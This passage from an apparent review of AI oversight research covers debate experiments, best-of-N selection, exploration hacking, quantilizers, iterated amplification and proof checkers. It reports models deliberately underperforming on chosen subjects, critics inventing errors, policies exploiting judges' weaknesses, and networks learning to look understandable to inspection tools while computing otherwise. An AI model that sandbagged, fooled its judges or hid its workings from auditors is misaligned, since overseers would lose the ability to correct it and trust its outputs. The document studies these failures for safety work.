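| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

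On code and logic, debate clearly helped three of the five critic-judge pairs. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge independently checked the critic's points. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise what it had read. The gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. Where debate helped, it reduced the false positive rate by 7 to 10 percentage points. This is the more useful kind of improvement for training, because accepting a wrong answer trains the policy to repeat it.

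RLAIF usually gives the judge only the solution. Compared with that baseline, debate in the mathematics rows helped one pair, made no real difference to another and hurt the third. All three judges scored higher with a critic than with the one-sided defence used in consultancy, but consultancy made them do worse than seeing the solution alone.

Even the successful judges may have relied more on the critic's verdict than on its arguments. The stronger Qwen judge classified 88% of cases correctly when the critic was right and 47% when the critic was wrong. Harder problems probably account for part of the drop, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judges largely accepted the critic's verdict without scrutiny. A reader also objected that because the critic was free to agree, the setup was a "scaffolded grader" rather than adversarial debate, and Elasky and colleagues accepted that their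 version is not adversarial. Their critics mostly erred by approving wrong solutions, whereas Kenton's trained critics hardly ever approved anything.

### People judging debates

People may use a critic differently than language models do. Carro and colleagues had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue for opposite statements about unfamiliar scientific and technological subjects. They arranged for about half of the human judges to start with a mistaken general belief about the subject. Among all the people who judged a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy stayed about the same with consultancy.

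Among language-model judges without planted beliefs, results ranged from an improvement for GPT-5.2 (84.9% to 90.4%) to a decline for the small model Gemma-3-4B (72.3% to 47.5%). Most of the proprietary judges already had the relevant factual knowledge and so had little room to improve, which means the comparison does not show that people are better judges in general. The Gemma-3-4B result shows that a debate can make a weak model's judgments less accurate.

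The tricks that work on language models also have some effect on people. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each read a debate about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used extra length, jargon, fallacies or repeated emphasis on early information. These tactics moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether it was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. The researchers had kept only versions that swayed at least one of six language models, so the tactics were stronger than random ones, but no debater had trained against people. The experiment could not show which of the four tactics was responsible.

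### Best-of-N in place of training

Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment (2026) looked for a less resource-intensive way to study training. For each problem they generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and, in some tests, 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker judge scored every combination. They could then vary the optimisation pressure on the solver and the critic separately and calculate which solution best-of-N would choose.

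If rank 1 is the worst of N solutions and rank N the best, a policy that draws n of them with replacement and keeps the best chooses the solution of rank r with probability

(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ.

With 50 solutions and 10 draws (n = 10), the judge's favourite has about an 18% chance of being selected, compared with 2% for a single draw. The critic's choice instead favours critiques that lower the score.

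On programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone raised the judge's approval and lowered accuracy. Adding a critic removed this effect. On abstract puzzles, the judge was more reliable, and selection raised accuracy by about 20 points even without a critic. Selecting stronger critiques did not measurably change accuracy on any task, so an ordinary prompted critic seemed to be enough. Adding a rebuttal helped on programming problems and puzzles but hurt on formal proofs, where letting the solver think longer worked better than debate.

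The main tests covered only 28 problems, so they could easily have missed a small benefit from a stronger critic. The calculation also becomes less reliable as selection gets stricter, because the result increasingly depends on a few of the sampled critiques.

### Why the experiments disagree

Kenton and colleagues found that the critic had to train with the solver, while Arcadia Alignment found that a fixed critic did just as well. The amount of optimisation may explain the difference. Best-of-10 can only choose among answers the model already gives, and treats every problem separately. In training, a model can learn a trick on one problem and apply it to all the others. When Kenton and colleagues trained on a fifth of their data, learning to convince the judge carried over to new problems more easily than learning mathematics did, perhaps because a judge has the same weaknesses whatever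 the question. A fixed critic would probably have such weaknesses too, and the solver would find them in a long training run. Arcadia Alignment also suggests that critic optimisation might matter once the solver has begun to exploit an ordinary critic.

Models have less to gain from debate training when the tasks are easy. According to Kenton and colleagues, the policy that Wells and colleagues trained could solve most of its problems from the start, and the critic and judge also had little left to learn about them. Wells and colleagues limited the policy's reasoning to 768 tokens, which Kenton and colleagues think was meant to leave room for improvement. A critic that sees mostly correct solutions has few real errors to report, so bluster may be the easiest way for it to earn reward. The solver at Google DeepMind still made many mistakes, so the critic had real errors to point out.

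Whether a rebuttal is worthwhile seems to depend on the judge's strength. Rebuttals added nothing in the tests by Elasky and colleagues or with Google DeepMind's standard judge, but they helped Google DeepMind's judge when its reasoning was turned off. They also helped Arcadia Alignment's judge, which gave a single-token verdict without reasoning, on two of three tasks. A judge may need the solver's reply only when it cannot check the critique itself and might otherwise believe whoever spoke last. This explanation fits the results, but nobody has varied the judge's strength while holding the tasks and models constant across all these protocols.

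### Policies that hold back

Debate also requires both players to try to win. In *exploration hacking*, a model deliberately avoids behaviour that training would reward, so that it never learns that behaviour. Kenton and colleagues ran a mild test of this by instructing the solver to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and peak accuracy recovered to about its usual level. With the weakened judge, a critic told to mislead kept inventing errors, but the solver's accuracy still improved.

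Brown, Kirch and colleagues got a less reassuring result when they told a model to fail on only one subject. They first trained the model to answer every question wrongly, then trained it through debate while telling it to keep failing on health questions, which made up about 14% of the training questions. Accuracy recovered well on other subjects but much more slowly on health questions, where longer debates slowed it further.

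The judge usually penalised the model's attempts to fail, so the model was not fooling it. Instead, the instruction had stopped what the model learned on other subjects from carrying over to health. Without the instruction, learning transferred almost perfectly. With health questions making up half of the training questions, accuracy on both groups recovered at the same rate, but developers could rebalance the questions this way only if they knew which subject a model was neglecting.

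Brown and colleagues also isolated the effect of a weak judge. They trained a critic to accept false health claims, then rewarded it for rejecting them. At first it caught 8% of the false claims. With a judge that always penalised its mistakes, it caught 74% by the end of training and was still improving. The critic recovered more slowly when the judge penalised mistakes less reliably. A weak judge can therefore slow the removal of an existing fault, apart from any new ones that the policy learns to exploit.

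### Tasks without an answer key

All the experiments that trained or selected policies for winning debates used tasks with known answers. In mathematics, a critic can quote a false step, and a judge can check it. A critic of a research plan may have to argue that an assumption is unrealistic or that a result will not generalise, and a skilful opponent can dispute either point indefinitely. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find it harder to recognise persuasive but unsound arguments in such debates. Their judge could also solve most of the problems alone, but a judge overseeing work beyond its ability may not be able to.

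Debate may be more useful on tasks where finding a serious flaw is enough to reject the work than it was in mathematics. There, the judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, not whether the reasoning was sound. Even if the critic exposed a flawed step, the answer could still be right, and the judge might have to solve the problem to find out.

Kenton and colleagues kept the answer key out of the reward, but they used it to discover that the judge was failing, that numbered steps did not help and that short critiques did. On tasks without an answer key, developers could still notice that a critic was winning every debate or writing longer and longer attacks, but they would find it much harder to tell whether the critic had become better at finding errors or at inventing them.

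Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest using a stronger language model as the standard of truth on such tasks, with a smaller policy and judge in training. This would make the experiment possible, but policies trained against one language-model judge have already fooled stronger judges they were not trained against. The experiment would appear to succeed if the policy and critic misled both the judge and the stronger model. Human experts could separately check a sample of cases, if they had enough time to investigate each one and formed their own view before reading the debate.

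## Designs that need less of the judge

Better judges, trained critics and debate protocols are meant to produce verdicts that hold up even when an AI system searches for the judge's mistakes. Some researchers would rather not depend on such verdicts. One proposal is to build AI systems that do not seek the judge's approval. Other designs accept a fallible judge but limit how hard the system searches for high scores, how much of the work the judge sees, or how much damage one error can do.

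### Agents that do not seek approval

In a series of essays in 2022, the alignment researcher Alex Turner criticised designs in which one part of an AI proposes plans, a judge rates them, and the AI aims for the highest rating. Turner's example is an AI meant to make diamonds, whose judge estimates how many diamonds each plan would produce. Turner argues that such an AI aims for high estimates rather than diamonds, so it would prefer a plan that tricks the judge into an enormous estimate over one that produces many diamonds.

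The argument relies on the *optimiser's curse*, which is that the highest-rated of many options is usually overrated. Suppose a million plans are equally good and the judge's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-rated plan will be overrated by about 4.9 on average, compared with about 1.5 with ten plans. Errors on real plans can be far larger than a bell curve would produce, because some plans might manipulate the person whose opinion the judge predicts. Turner was about 95% confident that nobody would train a judge able to withstand an AI of this kind, and about 90% confident even if the judge was somewhat smarter than the AI.

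In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022), Turner adds that nobody has found a robust judge even for goals as simple as putting a strawberry on a plate. Turner takes this as a sign that the design is at fault, because the complexity of human values cannot explain a failure on such simple goals.

Turner's alternative is to give the AI the values themselves. A mother who wants her son to take school seriously could make him care about doing whatever she would rate as hard work, or about working hard itself. At first both versions of the boy study. As the first gets smarter, he learns that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher and gives undeserved credit for time spent near the teacher. Eventually he might find an argument that makes her approve of anything. The second has no reason to look for flaws in her judgment.

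*Alignment allows "nonrobust" decision-influences and doesn't require robust grading* (2022) explains why Turner thinks these values could be imperfect. Turner describes a value as a large collection of influences on decisions. A person who values candy might have thousands of them, such as a tendency to look for candy when hungry, and would still value candy after losing a few. An AI that valued diamonds and could reflect on its own thinking could still make mistakes, but it would not search for them, and it would avoid lines of thought likely to fool it. If it expected to get fewer real diamonds by simulating a deceptive superintelligence than by improving its manufacturing methods, it would work on the manufacturing methods.

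Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, asked how the mother would instil the right value. She might end up with a boy who values difficult challenges, so he keeps enrolling in harder courses and getting worse grades. Similarly, developers who reward an AI for making diamonds might sometimes reward it for pictures of diamonds by mistake, and the AI might then pursue pictures with all its ability. Steven Byrnes objected that the conflict remained but was harder to see. If the AI's idea of a diamond differs from its designer's, the AI will find what the designer would call an exploit but the AI would consider a clever way to make diamonds.

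Charles Foster defended Turner's design on the grounds that it needs fewer things to go right. An approval-seeking AI needs the intended aim and a judge that no plan can fool, while an AI with its own values needs only the intended aim. Shah answered that both requirements may come from the same difficulty, evaluating the AI's plans correctly. Developers must do this to avoid reinforcing the wrong values, and if they can do it, they already have a robust judge. Foster accepted that the advantage of Turner's design was not obvious, but still considered the design more promising.

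Turner answers that grading an AI during training differs from building an AI that wants high grades. Rewards shape a network as a chisel shapes a statue, and a chisel does not have to look like the statue. On this view, developers only have to reward the AI correctly in the situations it actually meets, until it is clever enough to protect its own values during further training. That is a much weaker requirement than having a judge that is right about every plan the AI could imagine, and it resembles Greenblatt's claim that a reward model need only be right about the current policy's likely answers.

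Training experiments show that even the weaker requirement is hard to meet. Small policies soon exploited their judges' errors, and they did not need to have approval as a goal to do so. But the work on inoculation prompting supports Turner's view of reward. Rewarding the same hacking had different effects on behaviour in other settings when the prompt permitted the hacking, so what a model learns from a reward evidently depends on more than the rewarded behaviour.

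Wei Dai doubted that reflection would protect the finished agent. People have values of their own, yet they invent and join destructive ideologies, sometimes when nobody is trying to deceive them. An AI as capable as a whole society would have to consider at least as many ideas as that society does, and might come across as many dangerous ones. Turner gave this some weight but maintained that an agent that occasionally comes across a bad idea is much safer than one that searches for ideas that would fool a judge.

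### Quantilizers

Developers can also keep a fallible judge and limit the search for high scores. Jessica Taylor proposed one way to do this, the *quantilizer*, while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the proposal, gives the example of an AI told to win money on the stock market. If its goal does not mention market crashes, the AI may cause one by accident.

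A quantilizer starts with a *base distribution* of actions that its designers trust, such as the trades a competent person might make. It ranks these actions by the judge's score and picks at random from the top share q, in proportion to how likely each was to begin with. Let γ(a) be the base probability of an action a, and let c(a) be the harm it would do that the judge fails to count, where c(a) is never negative. An action in the top share then has probability γ(a)/q, and every other action has probability zero. The expected harm is therefore

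Σ_top γ(a)c(a)/q ≤ (1/q) Σ_all γ(a)c(a).

The sum on the right is the expected harm from the base distribution, so choosing from the top 1% can raise expected harm at most a hundredfold. If people's trades would crash the market one time in a billion, the quantilizer's trades would do so at most one time in ten million. The bound does not depend on the judge's scores, so it holds however badly the judge errs, even if the harmful actions get the highest scores.

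The same arithmetic limits the benefits. If people would make a certain brilliant trade once in a million times, the quantilizer would make it at most once in 10,000. The introductory post *explained simply quantilizers* describes this as giving up some capability for more safety, and says developers can adjust the balance by changing q.

The guarantee also fails if c can be negative, as when actions have large side benefits that the judge does not count. Benefits and harms might then cancel out in the base distribution, but the quantilizer could select only the harmful actions. The bound is also much weaker for harm that takes several decisions. Suppose a disaster happens only if five runs each produce a particular bad choice, which has a one in a thousand chance under the base distribution. If the runs are independent, the chance of disaster is 10⁻¹⁵. Quantilizing each run could raise the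 chance of each bad choice to one in ten and the chance of disaster to 10⁻⁵, a ten-billionfold increase. Designers can avoid this by applying the rule once to a whole plan, but they then need a trusted distribution of whole plans.

Such a distribution may be hard to find. Turner questioned whether any suitable cutoff exists if the base distribution weights all possible plans equally, because few of the high-scoring plans might actually make diamonds. Human behaviour is a safer base, but it contains few solutions to problems that people cannot solve. Training a quantilizer is also an open problem, according to a co-author of a proposal for risk-averse AI, speaking in a discussion in the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought.

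### How a KL penalty compares

The KL penalty in RLHF also keeps a policy close to a trusted starting point, but it limits the average change rather than the change in any one output's probability. A quantilizer that samples from the top 1% of its base model's outputs has a KL divergence of log 100, or about 4.6, from that model. Another policy with the same KL divergence could produce an output about 38% of the time that the base model would produce once in a million. The quantilizer could produce it at most once in 10,000.

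A KL penalty can provide a similar guarantee if the judge's scores are bounded. The policy that exactly maximises the penalised reward has

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) exp(R(x, y)/λ).

If the scores lie within a range of width w, no output can become more than exp(w/λ) times as likely as before. With w = 1 and λ = 0.22, this factor is about 94, close to the quantilizer's factor of 100. But most reward models can give arbitrarily high scores, so a single grossly overrated output could outweigh the penalty. Training also only approximates the ideal policy.

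Best-of-N has such a limit without any penalty. An output has N chances to be drawn, so selection can make it at most N times as likely. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* treats best-of-N as a form of quantilization and suggests training a model to imitate the selected outputs, which would avoid drawing N samples for every request. The model would have to imitate them very closely to preserve the limit, because even a small inaccuracy could make a rare, harmful output much more likely.

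### Imitation and iterated amplification

If q is 100%, a quantilizer makes no use of the judge and imitates its base distribution. An imitator trained on human work makes mistakes about as often as people do, because nothing in its training favours mistakes that look good. Developers can add some selection by ranking the demonstrations and training only on the best tenth, which can raise the average harm in the training data at most tenfold. A pure imitator can also slightly outperform the people it copies, since it may average out their random slips, but larger improvements have to come from something other than imitation.

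Iterated amplification lets a model trained by imitation delegate sub-questions to copies of itself. To assess whether a long contract is fair, it might use some copies to work out what each clause requires and others to work out how the clauses interact. The next model learns to imitate the combined answer. This training doesn't maximise a score, so a convincing wrong answer has no advantage over a correct one.

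The process still contains a judge, because the model that reads the replies has to decide which to accept. If each question leads to three others, through six levels below the original, the tree contains 1,093 questions. If the model has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of making a mistake on each question, about two thirds of such trees contain at least one mistake.

How much harm this does depends on how often a wrong reply spoils the answer above it. If ε is the error rate on a single question, b the number of sub-questions and r the chance that a wrong reply is passed on, the error rate at the top of a tree with d levels below it is roughly

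ε(1 + br + (br)² + … + (br)ᵈ),

as long as the result is small. With three sub-questions and r = 0.2, br is 0.6 and the error rate at the top stays below 0.25%, however deep the tree. With r = 0.5, br is 1.5, and six levels raise the error rate to about 3.2%. Adding levels then makes the answers less reliable.

An ordinary mistake may look odd enough for the model reading it to reject, but an adversarial reply is one that makes its reader fail, so r could be close to 1. One bad answer could then spread through the whole tree. If it reaches the top, the next model learns to give it directly, and later rounds start from a model that already has the fault.

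*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* notes that recognising an exploit may be easier than producing one, so a model might not be able to fool copies of itself. But models do not always recognise their own errors, and Zhou's self-judging policy missed some of its own. That policy was trained to win its own approval, however, which iterated amplification avoids.

### Making the whole harder to fool than its parts

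A majority vote among copies of a model can correct random mistakes. If each copy errs 10% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority of three copies errs 2.8% of the time. Voting does not help against an adversarial example, because all three copies read the same input and make the same mistake. Paul Christiano, who proposed iterated amplification, used the term *security amplification* for the harder task of combining copies so that inputs that fool the combination are harder to find than inputs that fool a single copy.

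If each round of amplification made exploits ten times as hard to find, six rounds would make them a million times as hard, but no round is guaranteed to bring such a gain. Search in Go is a form of amplification, and it made KataGo harder to beat without removing the flaw in the network that guided the search. To do better, the combined copies should avoid showing any one copy an input that would fool it.

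One such design, *low-bandwidth oversight*, shows a person, or a model that imitates the person, only small pieces of a task at a time. A phrase of two or three words has little room for the kind of manipulative argument an essay can contain. Small pieces are also easier to test. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 100 million two-word messages, which one person could read in a little over three years at one per second, and a large team could read in days. Three-word messages would take one person more than 30,000 years, so exhaustive testing is possible only if the pieces are tiny.

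Low-bandwidth oversight causes a severe loss of ability. A translator relies on a feel for the whole sentence, and an experienced editor may notice that a report does not hang together before being able to say why. People would have to turn such skills into explicit steps, each small enough to need almost no context, and some knowledge may be lost in the process. The number of steps also grows enormously, and steps that are harmless separately can be harmful together. A program assembled from thousands of approved instructions may do something that nobody who saw only one instruction could have noticed.

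Two experiments from 2026 tested much milder limits. Kenton and colleagues set a word limit for critics, which kept debate training from collapsing. Akinwande and colleagues found that split checklists made a judge harder to fool but did not stop an attacker who adapted to its verdicts.

### Tolerating a judge that fails

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* favours what it calls *fault-tolerant alignment*, and compares it to computer security, where engineers fix the flaws in each program and also restrict what it may do, to limit the damage from a break-in. They still need some parts they can trust, but small components are easier to secure than a large system.

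Developers can use several kinds of checks. One might test a system with difficult inputs, while another examines its internal workings. If developers stop whenever any check raises an alarm, a bad system has to fool every check to get through. This rule also produces more false alarms. If three independent checks each reject 5% of good systems, together they reject about 14%.

Using different kinds of checks matters more than using many checks. The essay warns that attacks often transfer between models and that a system could combine attacks on several of them. In 2026, a policy trained against Zhou's panel of language models became more likely to fool all its members at once. Cunningham and colleagues had more success with a classifier and a probe that used different information, but they tested the pair against human attackers. A policy trained against both might learn to satisfy both.

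Developers can also return the policy to an earlier checkpoint after correcting the judge, as Gleave suggested for RLHF. An attack can then succeed the first time it appears, as long as the judge learns from it well enough to stop it the next time. Comparing a policy trained with the corrected judge to one trained with the old judge could also reveal exploits, because the two should behave differently where the old judge was wrong. Wolf and colleagues had good results with resets in 2025.

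The method takes extra computation, though. If a run of 1,000 steps goes wrong at steps 200, 400, 600 and 800, and developers restart from the beginning each time, they need 3,000 steps in total. That may be acceptable for four exploits, but not if each correction blocks only one narrow variant, as happened with KataGo's rings, because the number of restarts could grow with no clear end.

Finally, developers can keep some checks out of training. The essay cites a 2017 experiment by Papernot and colleagues on image classifiers trained against small perturbations. Standard attacks on the trained classifiers failed, but attacks developed on another model still worked. Training had hidden the weakness without removing it. A tool for inspecting a network's internal workings could fail similarly if developers trained the network to satisfy it. The network might learn to appear understandable when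 inspected with the tool while computing its answers in some other way.

The essay therefore recommends preventing the main system from querying such tools and keeping their results out of its training. Even a few attempts can reveal a lot. The unchanged attack on KataGo rarely beat Leela Zero, but a Go player on the team adapted the strategy after only a few games of trial and error and won often. Repeated audits provide the same kind of feedback, so developers would need to save at least one check for the final decision.

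This protects auditors better than it protects the judge that supplies the reward, because that judge has to see the policy's outputs and affect its training. For that judge, the essay instead recommends reducing the adversarial pressure through imitation or limited optimisation.

### Proof checkers

In some fields, the judge can be a program that checks work exactly. A *proof checker* reads a proof written in a formal language and tests whether every step follows from earlier steps by fixed rules. Confident wording, length and resemblance to good proofs don't affect the result. The checker applies the same rules even if a policy submits a million attempts, and it can check proofs far too long for any person to follow.

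A proof checker is an exception to the pattern Turner described. Turner accepted that a rule which approves only a few plans written in advance cannot be fooled, but such a rule gets nothing new from the AI. Turner claimed that nobody knows how to build a judge for real-world plans that reliably picks out one that does what people wanted and that they could not have written themselves. A proof checker can accept proofs that nobody could have written in advance because whether a proof follows the rules is exactly defined.

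A checker can contain bugs, and a policy under strong optimisation pressure might find them. Designers reduce this risk by leaving the final decision to a small part of the checker, and by running the same proof through independently written checkers. They have more trouble getting the *specification* right, which is the formal statement that the proof establishes. Suppose a developer asks for a sorting program and a proof that its output is always in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this specification, so the developer also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

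Other mistakes are harder to see. A theorem whose assumptions contradict one another is easy to prove but applies to nothing. In Lean, a widely used proof language, dividing a number by zero gives zero by convention, so a familiar formula may not have its usual meaning. A proof that a car's software always keeps to the speed limit may assume that the speedometer is accurate. In each case the proof can be correct even though the program or car does something its owner did not want.

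A person therefore still has to judge whether the specification expresses what was meant. This is often easier than judging the work itself, since a specification may take ten lines where the proof takes thousands. If people write the specification before the policy starts its search, the policy also cannot make the text persuasive. This protection weakens if an AI drafts the specification and receives a reward when people approve it, because it can then learn to write statements that look stronger than they are.

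Exact checking also covers only part of the work that alignment schemes need to judge. It could settle the mathematical steps in a debate, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest, but nobody has a formal definition of an honest summary or a sound research plan. Developers can formally specify parts of these tasks, such as whether a quotation appears in its source, but a policy that passes every formal test can still mislead by quoting selectively.
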